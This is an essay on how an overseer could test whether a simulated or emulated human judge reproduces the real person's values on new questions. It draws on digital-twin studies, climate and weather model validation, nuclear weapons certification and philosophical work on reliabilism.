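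Schons expects the first emulations of simple animals within years. If those succeed, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, costing about a billion dollars, and the first human emulation in the late 2040s, costing tens of billions, with an uncertainty of decades. Better AI should make it faster to trace neurons in images, but people or robots would still have to preserve, cut and photograph the tissue. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped at this level of detail is about a cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked 104 of its neurons. An overseer who wanted a simulated judge before the 2040s would therefore probably have to use an imitation learned from text.

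### A thousand simulated Americans

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for roughly two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person. They compared the model's answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, with the person's own, and asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later.

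The best-known result of the original version is that the simulations were 85 per cent accurate. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is an adjusted score, not the share of answers that matched. If a person repeats 80 per cent of their answers two weeks later and the model matches 68 per cent, the adjusted score is 68/80, or 85 per cent. The adjustment is reasonable because nobody should expect a model to predict answers that the person wouldn't give twice.

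Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Dividing their results by the people's own consistency of 79.5 per cent gives the adjusted scores in the last column:

| Source of the answers | Answers that matched | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model given only demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
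| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 95% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A score of 92 per cent makes the model sound closer to a perfect copy than it is, because anyone could score 75 per cent by giving the most common answer every time, without knowing who the person was. The model covers about two thirds of the remaining distance, gaining 13.5 of the 20.2 points between 59.3 and 79.5. That is a real achievement, but it leaves about a third of what was distinctive and stable in people's answers unexplained.

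An imperfect copy can also score 100 per cent or more. Suppose that on close cases the judge chooses the older claimant nine times in ten, at random. Two of her answers then agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A program that always chooses the older claimant matches her 90 per cent of the time, so its adjusted score is about 110 per cent (90 ÷ 82). A perfect copy, whose answers vary as hers do, scores only 100. The score also counts every mismatch equally, however serious.

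### Digital twins on new questions

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) made similar imitations, called digital twins, of 2,058 Americans. Each person answered more than 500 questions about personality, abilities and preferences. The twins then predicted the same people's answers to questions from well-known experiments on judgment and choice. The twins scored 71.7 per cent, and the people scored 81.7 per cent at matching their own earlier answers, so the twins' adjusted score was about 88 per cent. Random guessing scored 59.2 per cent, or 72 per cent after adjustment, because near misses earned partial credit.

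Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited people from this group to take part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. On a similar scale with partial credit, the twins, which were built from more than 500 answers per person, scored 0.748. That was barely higher than the scores of models given only each person's demographic details (0.746) or no information about the person (0.734).

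The data beyond demographics added a little information about how people differ. Peng and colleagues give an example in which two similar people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics might answer 3 for both. The full twins might answer 3 and 5, which are just as far off on average but put the two people in the right order. For each question, Peng and colleagues correlated people's answers with those of their twins. The average correlation was 0.20, where 1 would mean a perfect match in relative terms and 0 no relation. With demographics alone, it was about 0.15.

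A correlation calculated the other way, across many questions for one person, tends to be much higher. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports the two separately for this reason. Almost everyone approves of kindness more than theft, so the ratings of a twin built without any information about the judge will still correlate with hers across questions. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly concludes that a low average error on personality questionnaires is not in itself evidence that a model has captured an individual.

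In Park and colleagues' newer results, the best simulations agreed with the person 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 per cent of the time, whereas Peng's twins were closer to the generic model than to the person. The newer model may explain some of this difference, though Peng and colleagues also tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement. The questions probably matter too, since Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews stated the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave enough information to infer the answers to about another four in ten.

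When their participants played games for real money, the extra information didn't help. The simulations' average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting that everyone would make the average choice. What people say about themselves in an interview may not reveal how they will act when generosity costs them money. An overseer who has only the judge's speeches and essays should worry about this more than one who has her rulings.

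People who know the original are also harder to convince. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained imitations of one volunteer on ten years of private messages. Five strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer found one of the imitations more convincing than the volunteer's real answers. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years most often picked the real answers, so the result depended on the examiner, as in Christiano's test. The study covered one person and used a small language model, so a better imitation might well fool the friends too.

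### Moral questions

Language models can predict average moral opinion very well. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 actions, from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone, had a correlation of 0.95 with average human ratings. A model can get this right by reproducing the common view that harming someone is worse than yelling.

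A simulation can also predict how opinion divides without modelling any particular person. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system, small enough to run on a laptop, that used no interviews or individual records. On opinion surveys, its predicted spread of answers differed from the real one by about 0.06. For example, if a country were split evenly on a policy, the system might predict 56 per cent in favour and 44 per cent against. This would be useful to a government, but it wouldn't show which side the judge is on.

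*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested predictions of individual moral choices. Forty-six adults typed their answers to an AI interviewer for about an hour, then chose what to do in 25 everyday dilemmas with no correct answer. GPT-5 read each transcript and predicted that person's choices. It got 40.0 per cent right, compared with 39.2 per cent when it had no information about the person. Predicting the most popular answer for everyone got 40.7 per cent. The results rule out any benefit from the interview larger than about three percentage points.

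To find out why, Su and colleagues had a different model look for the source of each error on the multiple-choice dilemmas. In 85 per cent of cases, the transcript contained nothing that favoured the person's choice over the other options. When it did contain something relevant, the option it favoured was right less often than the most popular answer. The same transcripts did help GPT-5 guess people's personality types, so the interviews revealed what people were like but not how they weighed one value against another.

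The sample was small, and some of the errors may come from people who would have chosen differently on another day. The judge's imitator would also have far more to work from than an hour of typing. Her rulings record decades of decisions between competing claims, with her reasons, which the transcripts lacked. An imitation could therefore plausibly predict her next ruling on compensation, but the rulings are weaker evidence of what she would decide about the water pipes, a kind of choice she has never faced.

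Given these results, an overseer can't infer that a simulated judge has the real judge's values from their agreement on most moral questions, because she will agree with most other people on those questions too. The overseer should compare the simulation with a model given no information about her, or with simulations of other judges, and count only the cases where their answers differ. If the judge agrees with her profession on 80 of 100 cases, a simulation can match her on those 80 without any information about her, so only the other 20 can provide evidence that it matches her in particular.

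### Predicting what a patient would want

Hospitals face a version of this problem when a patient can't make decisions, and doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. A 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler covered 16 studies in which patients and their chosen or legal representatives answered the same questions about treatment, mostly in hypothetical cases. The representatives correctly predicted the patient's answer 68 per cent of the time.

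That figure is the raw share of answers that matched. If patients would repeat 80 per cent of their own choices, the relatives' adjusted score would be 85 per cent, the same as the headline score for Park's original simulations. Comparing a raw score with an adjusted one can therefore be misleading. Even the matching adjusted scores don't show that the relatives and the simulations are equally good, because they answered different questions.

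An older proposal was to predict a patient's wishes from those of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that this ignores the patient's own values. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a *personalised patient preference predictor*, a language model trained on material such as the patient's past treatment decisions, messages and other writing. They argued that it could be more accurate than demographic prediction and would better reflect the patient's own reasons. Their paper did not measure how well such a system works.

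Studies of digital twins give mixed support to the idea that personal information improves a simulation. It improved Park's simulations, but hardly improved Peng's or those of Su and colleagues, whose dilemmas are perhaps the closest to a decision about treatment. Toubia and colleagues also found an error that would matter a great deal in a hospital. They asked people and their digital twins whether they would accept a vaccine with a 5 per cent chance of killing them to prevent a flu with a 10 per cent chance of killing them. About 45 per cent of the people refused, but only 4 per cent of the twins did.

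A predictor with the same leaning would predict consent for many patients who would have refused treatment. Its average accuracy might still look better than a relative's if most patients want most treatments. A fair trial would test relatives, the demographic predictor and the personalised one on the same patients, ask those patients twice what they would choose, and report wrongly imposed and wrongly withheld treatments separately.

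### Asking a simulated population

*For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* (2026) proposes simulation-augmented generation (SAGE) for chatbots that people ask for moral advice, so that the answers don't rely on any one person's judgment. The chatbot would choose a suitable group of people, ask simulations of its members for their views, and combine these into an answer. It would also show the user who was consulted and how representative they were, and let the user choose a different group. The aim is to show people the range of opinion so that they can make up their own minds.

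For this purpose, errors about individuals matter less if they cancel out across the group, but some don't. In Peng's studies, the twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. In Toubia's, about 45 per cent of people supported more deportations, while 74 per cent of their twins opposed them. A user who consulted those twins would think the public was much more united than it is, and the people whose views the twins missed would be mostly on one side. Park's richer simulations closed about half of the gap in variation, so better data would help.

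An AI that has to choose between the treatment and the pipes can't leave the decision to a user in this way. If it consulted a thousand simulated judges and 520 preferred the treatment, it would need a rule for turning that vote into a ranking. Someone would also have to decide whether a narrow majority should settle the matter and whether people not yet born should have had a simulated vote.

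## Whether a match on tested questions extends to untested ones

An AI would most need Ana's judgment on questions that nobody has put to the judge. If the judge has already ranked the treatment and the water pipes, the overseer can use that ranking. Claim 3 is that Ana's match with the judge extends to questions the judge hasn't answered. Climate scientists rely on a similar claim when they check their models against the climate of the past century or so and then use them to forecast a climate with twice the carbon dioxide, which nobody has measured.

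### Adequate for one purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that nobody should call a model good or bad without saying what it is for. In her terms, a model is *adequate* for a purpose if people who use it in a given way and in given circumstances are very likely to achieve that purpose. One of her examples is a model of storm surge, the rise of the sea near a hurricane, which may be adequate for forecasting whether the water will pass a danger level in the next 48 hours in a climate like today's. Someone using the model to plan a sea wall for 2100 would need separate evidence that it is adequate for that purpose.

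Likewise, Ana might be adequate for ranking two health policies as the judge would after a day's thought, if neutral staff describe the policies. She might still be inadequate for drafting a space colony's constitution, or for ranking the same two policies when a lobbyist has written the descriptions.

Parker describes several kinds of evidence that a model is adequate. Its design can be enough to rule it out, since a climate model with no moving ocean can't show how currents will change. Engineers can test its components, although a large error in one may not matter if another reliably corrects it. They can also test the model directly on a sample of its intended uses. If they can't, they can test it on other uses and judge how far the results carry over. For example, rather than wait for a nuclear accident to test a model of how radioactive material spreads, scientists might check it on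 other materials released elsewhere. If those places were flat and the reactor stands among hills, success there is only weak evidence that the model will work at the reactor.

The overseer has only indirect tests for questions that nobody has faced, and people sometimes combine such tests loosely. In Parker's main example, a Dutch team built a model to compare water policies for the Rhine delta up to 2100. They checked it against past years and asked experts whether its responses to changes, such as different dikes, seemed plausible. They concluded that the model was adequate because it had passed every check on their list, but didn't explain why those checks were enough.

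The standard is also hard to apply when the people who build something don't know how others will use it. Wallis (2026) makes this objection in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, about scientific data whose producers and users are different people. Ana's engineers would have the same problem if they finished her before anyone knew what the AI would ask.

### A climate model that made the ice age too cold

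A climate model's *climate sensitivity* is the eventual warming it predicts after the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In CMIP6, a project in which research centres around the world run the same experiments on their models, sensitivities ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C, according to *Constraining the climate sensitivity in CESM2 through simulation of the Last Glacial Maximum*. The American model CESM2 had a sensitivity of 5.3°C, while its predecessors had 3 to 4°C. Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model Version 2*, counted eight CMIP6 models above 5°C.

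Present-day observations gave little reason to reject CESM2, which reproduced twentieth-century warming well and by many measures matched the observed climate better than its predecessor. But twentieth-century warming is a poor test of a model's sensitivity to greenhouse gases. Those gases warmed the planet while industrial haze cooled it, so a model that exaggerates both effects can still get the net warming right.

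Zhu and colleagues therefore ran the model on the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. The air then held less carbon dioxide, ice sheets covered much of the north, and there was no industrial haze to offset an excessive response. CESM2 simulated a planet more than 11°C colder than in preindustrial times. Chemical traces in old sediments suggest a cooling of roughly 4.4 to 6.8°C. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the model's sensitivity was incompatible with the ice age evidence and that its forecasts of future warming were probably too high.

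Climate scientists later traced much of the error to the model's clouds. The program placed an inappropriate limit on the number of ice crystals in a cloud, and it calculated cloud processes in time steps that were too long. A coarser version of the model cooled by 9.0°C in the ice age. Removing the limit reduced the cooling to 6.9°C. Shortening the time steps as well reduced it to 6.4°C and lowered the sensitivity from 6.1 to 4.0°C. A model built on these changes still matched the twentieth century well, so a comparison with that century could not have shown which version to believe.

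The hot models also forced climate scientists to decide how to combine forecasts. They had commonly given every up-to-date model equal weight, a practice called model democracy, but doing so now would have produced much more alarming forecasts than decades of earlier research had. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, a 2022 conference talk, describes how they instead gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other quantities. This put Parker's standard into practice. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used several kinds of evidence, including past climates, to estimate that the sensitivity was likely between 2.5 and 4°C.

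Two things support a climate forecast beyond the measured range: physical laws that hold in any climate, and evidence from past climates that wasn't used to build the model. CESM2 used such laws and still went wrong, because no model can calculate every cloud from them, and the approximate rules used instead can fail in a new climate.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Machine-learned weather models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, instead of starting from physical laws. On most overall scores, they now match or beat physics-based models. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether one of them, FourCastNet, could forecast storms stronger than any it had learned from.

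They removed from the training data every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they trained other copies on data with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept. They tested the copies on 20 Category 5 storms from later years.

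The copies trained on strong storms forecast the new ones fairly well, but the copies trained without them didn't. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, those copies forecast that the storm would weaken and then slowly recover, with its pressure staying above 980 hectopascals, but it fell below 970. Even when Sun and colleagues started them from a storm that was already very strong, the copies forecast that it would weaken towards the range in their training data. Yet on ordinary weather and weaker storms, they did as well as the copies that had seen strong storms, so a tester who looked only at the usual scores would have seen nothing wrong.

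Some knowledge did transfer. Copies trained without strong storms from the western Pacific, but with strong storms from elsewhere, were much better at forecasting Pacific ones. Winter storms outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressure, didn't help. Sun and colleagues think this is because a different process drives them. The model needed examples of storms that worked in the same way, not just storms with similar pressure.

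Later research is more favourable to newer models. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 studies. In the largest test of record-breaking weather, a physics-based model beat three machine-learned ones on heat, cold and wind records, although the learned models did better overall. But each of those learned models produces a single forecast, and training rewards it for staying close to the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38 or 44°C, such a model will forecast 41°C, so it will miss a record of 44°C even if its developers trained it perfectly.

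Newer models avoid this problem by producing many possible forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them with the leading physics-based system. Between 39 and 45 per cent of heat records in 2022 were hotter than all of the physics-based forecasts, while 9 to 21 per cent were hotter than all of the learned models' forecasts. With weather station readings as the truth, the gap was smaller, at about 62 and 51 per cent respectively. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for heat and cold but mixed results for wind. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the best learned model located cyclones better than the physics-based system for about 90 per cent of the 2025 storms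 that could be compared, but still underestimated their strongest winds.

These results don't overturn Sun's. As Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, weather that breaks a local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in the training data. In 2024 two learned models forecast extraordinary rain in Dubai up to eight days ahead. The rainfall was about twice the region's maximum in their training data, but the data included similar storms in other places. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes an experiment that did withhold extremes. A program trained without 96 of the longest and most intense storms, including Hurricane Harvey, still generated storms in the excluded range. However, the researchers gave it each storm's first rainfall and told it to produce an extreme storm, which is easier than forecasting that one is coming.

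A learned imitation of the judge might handle her first case about frozen embryos well because its training data included other people's arguments about embryos. But it might give the answer typical of those people instead of hers. An imitation that returns only her most likely answer would also hide any doubt, so the overseer should ask for the probability of each answer.

### Weapons certified without explosions

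The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test in September 1992, after more than a thousand such tests. Its weapons are now older than any it ever tested, and radioactive decay is slowly damaging the plutonium in them. Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories must report whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and whether they need an explosive test to find out. They rely on simulations, the old test results and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. In October 2025 President Trump called for nuclear testing to resume, but his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

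The laboratories use a method called *quantification of margins and uncertainties*. For each stage of the explosion, engineers calculate the lowest value at which the next stage will still work. The margin, M, is the difference between that threshold and the value they expect. The uncertainty, U, covers the possible error in both. They want M/U to be well above 1.

Suppose the first stage must release 100 units of energy to set off the second, and the simulation predicts 130. The margin is 30. If the prediction could be wrong by 10 units and the threshold by 5, the uncertainty is 15, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2. After another twenty years, the simulation might predict only 120, with a possible error of 16. The margin would then be 20 and the uncertainty 21, so the ratio would be below 1. The engineers could replace a part, renew the explosion-boosting gas more often, or do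 experiments to reduce the uncertainty.

The ratio is only as reliable as the estimate of U, which leaves out any kind of ageing that nobody has thought of. The laboratories limit this danger by keeping weapons close to designs they once exploded. Where they can, they also study ageing in advance, for example by mixing a faster-decaying form of plutonium into samples so that decades of damage build up in a few years.

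An overseer could use the same method. Suppose that Ana scores the treatment at 64 out of 100 and the pipes at 52, and that her scores vary by about 5 points when the engineers reword the question or change the quantities that the scan left uncertain. The margin of 12 is more than twice that uncertainty, but on a question unlike any she has faced, nobody knows how much larger the true uncertainty is. The weapons laboratories can avoid extrapolating far beyond their tests because they choose what goes into a weapon, whereas the overseer can do so only by refusing to use Ana on the questions for which the AI most needs her.

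### Why thirty models may be worth two

When nobody can check a forecast directly, it is tempting to trust it because several models agree. This works only if the models would go wrong in different ways. Suppose that *n* models each have a typical error σ and that the errors of any two have a correlation ρ. The average of the models then has a typical error of

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0, and averaging 30 models that each have a typical error of 1°C reduces the error to 0.18°C. If ρ is 0.5, averaging them reduces it only to 0.72°C, about the same as averaging two independent models. At that correlation, adding more models can't bring the error below 0.71°C.

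Climate models are related in this way because their builders read the same research, tune to the same observations and often share code. The US Department of Energy's model, which also had a sensitivity above 5°C, began as a branch of CESM. So the eight hottest models do not provide eight independent pieces of evidence that the planet is more sensitive than people thought.

Scientists can also end up checking a model against data that aren't independent of it. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that learned weather models depend on physics-based ones for their training data and usually for their starting conditions. Wessel and colleagues compared two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022, both made with versions of the same European forecasting model. One contained about 623,000 heat records and the other 796,000, but they shared only 317,000.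 Learned models tended to do better when tested against the reconstruction they had learned from. Similarly, if clerks drafted many of the judge's published opinions, an imitation trained on those opinions would do well on a test made from them, even if the imitation sounded more like the clerks than like her.

Emulations of ten judges would share the same simulator and theory of how neurons work, so a fault in that theory could push all ten towards the same wrong answer. Agreement between an emulation made from the judge's brain scan and an imitation trained on her rulings would be better evidence, because errors in a scan are mostly unrelated to gaps in a written record. If the two disagreed about a new question, at least one of them would be wrong about her, and the overseer would know to wait.

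### New questions and new conditions

Messori and colleagues describe a simple experiment from 2019 that shows the advantage of modelling a mechanism. Three equations by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz produce a chaotic path that loops through space without repeating. A neural network trained on the whole region the path runs through could reproduce the path almost perfectly. When the researchers removed part of the region from the training data, the network did very badly in that part. Anyone with the three equations could have calculated the missing part as easily as the rest.

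An emulation made from a scan models the rules the judge's neurons follow and the connections between them. Ana may never have considered a question about people in the year 2200, but her neurons would process it by the same rules as a question about a broken contract. If the engineers got the rules and connections right, that is reason enough to expect the match to extend to the new question. An imitation fitted to the judge's answers doesn't contain those rules, so it can be right about a new question only if that question resembles the old ones in the relevant way.

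But the argument covers only new questions, not new conditions. CESM2 also had a mechanism, and it failed when the climate moved outside the range in which its cloud rules worked. Ana's neurons would likewise enter an unfamiliar state if she ran for a simulated century, never slept or lost the hormones that her body used to supply. Rules that are accurate for an hour's conversation may leave out slow processes that matter after a year. The overseer should therefore trust a scanned emulation more on an unfamiliar question under normal conditions than on a familiar question after decades of isolation.

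Many real designs would combine simulation with learned models. Messori and colleagues report that combining learned and physics-based models gives some of the largest improvements in weather forecasts. Ana's engineers might likewise train a small program to correct the differences between her answers and the judge's. On untested questions, that correction would be a guess from past cases, so they should also record Ana's uncorrected answers.

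### Programs that fit for the wrong reason

A learned program can be right in some cases for a reason that doesn't hold in others. In December 2022 a cold front crossed the American High Plains, and temperatures fell by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Learned models predicted its arrival better than physics-based ones, which moved it too slowly. Messori and colleagues mention the possibility that the learned models gave the front the speed that fronts usually have. If so, they would do badly with a slow front.

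The judge's rulings could mislead a program in the same way. Suppose that in 300 compensation cases she always favoured the person who stood to lose more, and that this person was always alive and in the courtroom, since nobody else can bring a case. A program could fit all 300 rulings with either "favour whoever stands to lose more" or "favour whoever stands to lose more among the people present". The two rules agree on every case she has decided but differ when the choice is between this year's patients and people not yet born. More rulings of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish the rules.

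Christiano (2011) warned of an extreme version of this problem in *Hazards for formal specifications*. Suppose someone defines a person as the shortest program that reproduces the person's recorded behaviour. If the universe follows simple deterministic laws, that program may describe the whole universe, with no separate model of the person.

A program that simulates the whole universe could be shorter than one that describes the judge's brain. A human brain has very roughly a hundred trillion connections, and a program that listed the strength of each would be enormous. The laws of physics and a simple starting state might fit on a few pages, with some more text to specify where in the universe the judge's keyboard is. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists other candidates in between, such as a program that simulates the person's immediate surroundings or the whole Earth.

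A program that simulated the universe would reproduce everything the judge had ever typed. But nobody could simply take her out of the program and seat her at Christiano's imaginary terminal, because the program has no place to enter a question she never received. Nobody knows what it would return for such a question. Christiano also raised an early version of the problem that Xu later described, in which whoever simulates our world controls the answers.

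No engineer will ever run this search. Real training methods can only search small programs that run quickly, so they won't find the universe. But they have the same weakness, because they also reward a program only for fitting the data. An emulation made from a scan largely avoids this problem, because the engineers start from the judge's brain rather than searching for any program that produces her answers.

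### An ice age for the judge

Climate scientists could test CESM2 on the ice age because that very different climate left evidence. The judge may also have faced situations in which she had no earlier decision of her own to follow, such as her first case about frozen embryos or a flood in which she had to choose whom to evacuate first. The overseer could hold back such episodes and test whether the emulation makes the choices she made.

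For a learned imitation, the engineers would train only on what she wrote before the episode. They would also have to remove other people's later accounts of it, because a language model's training data may include news reports of a famous case. Then they would give the imitation the facts she had at the time and ask for a decision. They should also use Sun's control, training a second imitation on data with the same amount of ordinary material removed instead. If both fail, the problem may be too little data, but if only the first fails, the imitation can't generalize from her old cases to the new kind.

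If the simulation fails, the engineers can add a few unusual cases to the training material. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Sun's group found that as few as five simulated extreme storms could substantially improve a weather model's forecasts of extreme storms it had not seen. Physics-based models can generate as many such storms as the engineers need, but only the judge can say how she would decide an invented case.

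The test is harder to apply to a scanned emulation. If the engineers scan the judge at 55, Ana will remember what she decided at 40, and repeating it shows only that her memory survived, so the overseer needs episodes from after the scan. If the scan leaves the judge unharmed, the engineers can save a copy, wait until she has faced something new, and give the copy the same facts. They can't do this for her if the scan destroys her brain, but they could still try the method on volunteers once a harmless scan exists, which would be an indirect test in Parker's sense.

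A single life also contains few such episodes. Suppose each one is a choice between two options, and someone who knew only the usual opinion among judges would guess her choice 70 per cent of the time. That person would get five out of five right about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵) and nine out of nine about 4 per cent of the time, but few people can point to nine decisions that were unlike anything they had faced before. The engineers could collect more episodes by testing many judges, as long as they build all the imitations in the same way. That would show how often the method extends to new kinds of question, but the overseer would still have to assume that this judge is not an exception.

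## Trusting a reliable source without understanding it

Some errors will remain however well the overseer tests Ana. Claim 4 is that these errors are rare and mild enough to accept. An error here means an answer that differs from the judge's by enough to matter, such as ranking a famine above a drought, even if the judge herself is wrong. Since the overseer can't follow Ana's reasoning, any grounds for accepting the claim have to come from how engineers built her, how she has performed, and who has checked.

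People rely on many things they don't understand. In an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, someone who gets a good espresso from a reliable machine is more likely to get another than someone who got one by luck from a bad machine. The drinker doesn't need to know how either machine works. Goldman's *process reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Formanek's *computational reliabilism* applies this to computer simulations. On this view, people are justified in believing a reliable simulation's results, even if nobody can follow its steps.

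Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to know that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek also expect scientists to give reasons for trusting their methods. For example, one well-known model of how neighbourhoods become segregated needs a random starting arrangement. If the program that supplies the random numbers is faulty, nobody should trust the results, however good the rest of the model is. Each method therefore needs support from another, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends.

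A good record isn't enough either. Durán has since argued that a reliable system is one that would usually give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, including cases it hasn't handled before.

### Four sources of reliability

Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They consider verification and validation much stronger evidence than expert knowledge, but offer no way to measure how much each source contributes.

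For Ana, verification and validation would be the checks on her simulator and the comparisons with the judge. These are probably the best evidence the overseer could have, but the judge has time for only a limited number of comparisons.

*Robustness analysis* means checking whether models with different structures give the same result. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people in great detail, and the other divided the country into areas linked by travel. Both gave nearly the same date for the epidemic's peak, which is a good reason to believe that date. In the second, 5 to 10 per cent more of the population was infected, which the modellers could explain by its assumption that people within an area mix evenly.

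To get a different model in this sense, Ana's engineers would need something like a second simulator, written by another team, that included brain chemistry the first one left out. Changing the first simulator's settings wouldn't be enough. If both versions of Ana ranked the treatment above the pipes, the ranking probably wouldn't depend on either team's simplifications, though it could still depend on a fault in the scan they shared. If the two versions disagreed, the engineers would be worse off than the epidemic modellers, because they couldn't trace the disagreement to an assumption anyone understood.

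A method can have a *history of successes and failures*, just as a single program can. If the same engineers had already emulated 200 volunteers faithfully, we would have some reason to trust Ana from the start. But a method can do well in one place and badly in another. Durán's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which analysed cancer patients' data and recommended treatments. It had some success in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its results matched the local doctors' best diagnosis. Failures also teach engineers what to avoid. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients overdoses because of software errors that poor testing had missed, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent the overdoses. The engineers of the first human emulations would have no such history to learn from.

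Experts contribute by approving a model's assumptions and noticing when a result looks wrong. Durán describes a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but it reflected the care these patients received. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed care could have sent home patients who needed it, and doctors knew enough to see that.

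In Ana's case, neuroscientists could assess the simulator, and the judge's colleagues might recognise an answer that was out of character. But the colleagues would have no clear idea what to expect on a question nobody has faced. If they rejected every surprising answer, they would also reject those Ana had reached by thinking about the question longer than they had.

### One failure that outweighs a good record

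Humphreys, whose definition of opacity most philosophers start from, objected to reliabilism in a 2020 talk, arguing that the severity of errors matters as well as their number. A *statistically insignificant but serious error* is too rare to change a system's success rate noticeably, but so bad that people should stop treating the system as reliable. For example, a face-recognition program with an excellent record might identify an innocent person as a criminal.

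*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) uses the Ariane 5 explosion to illustrate the problem. The software that failed came from the earlier Ariane 4 rocket, where it had worked, and it had passed the tests on Ariane 5. Judged only by how often it had succeeded, it was reliable. Ana could likewise agree with the judge on 999,999 questions and then advise an AI not to intervene in a famine.

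Durán accepts that this is a serious challenge for reliabilism, but denies that one terrible error must always end people's trust in a system. He thinks they should first run the program again under similar conditions. If the error doesn't return, they may have been unlucky. If it recurs in independent runs, the program almost certainly has a systematic fault, and their reasons for trusting it were inadequate, mistaken or incomplete.

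His remedy depends on which of these is true. When surgical masks confuse a face-recognition program, people should suspend their trust until the masks come off or someone improves the program. If they have been using the wrong standard, such as treating facial features as a sign of criminality, they should replace it with a better one. Sometimes nobody has thought of the relevant check, as when NarxCare, a program that rates patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Durán relies on doctors and the wider community to question results like this and, if necessary, overrule them.

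Ana's engineers could easily repeat a question from the same saved state. But if they also restore the same random numbers, the program will repeat every step and give the same answer, even if it was a fluke. They should vary the small random disturbances that a real brain would have each time they ask. An AI could use the same method before acting, by asking each question several times and waiting if the answers differ.

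Durán grants that his conditions probably won't cover every case. Nobody could rerun the Ariane flight, for instance, and he classes that failure as a mistaken standard rather than bad luck. More generally, most of his remedies begin only after someone notices the error. In a forensic laboratory, DNA evidence may clear the suspect in time, but an AI that acts on Ana's advice about a famine may do irreversible harm before anyone objects. Some of her errors might never be noticed, because a policy that gives too little weight to people not yet born harms people who can't complain.

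Durán makes a stronger point when he asks whether Humphreys is demanding certainty. BenevolentAI, a system that searches medical data for treatments, identified an arthritis drug that helped people with COVID-19. The drug could be dangerous for patients with weak immune systems, but Durán sees no reason to distrust the system's advice about other patients. Similarly, an overseer who learned that Ana was unreliable on one kind of question could stop asking her those questions and keep asking her others. People also keep courts even though human judges make terrible mistakes, and they add appeals.

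### Reliable enough for what, and for whom?

Schmidt and Blatt argue that how reliable a source must be depends on the stakes. In an example they borrow from philosophical debates about knowledge, someone with a cheque to deposit sees a long queue at the bank on Friday and remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays. If a late deposit means a small fine, this memory seems good enough to count as knowledge. If it means disaster, the person ought to check the opening hours. Even if stakes don't affect what a person knows, as some philosophers hold, an overseer deciding whether to act needs better evidence when more is at stake.

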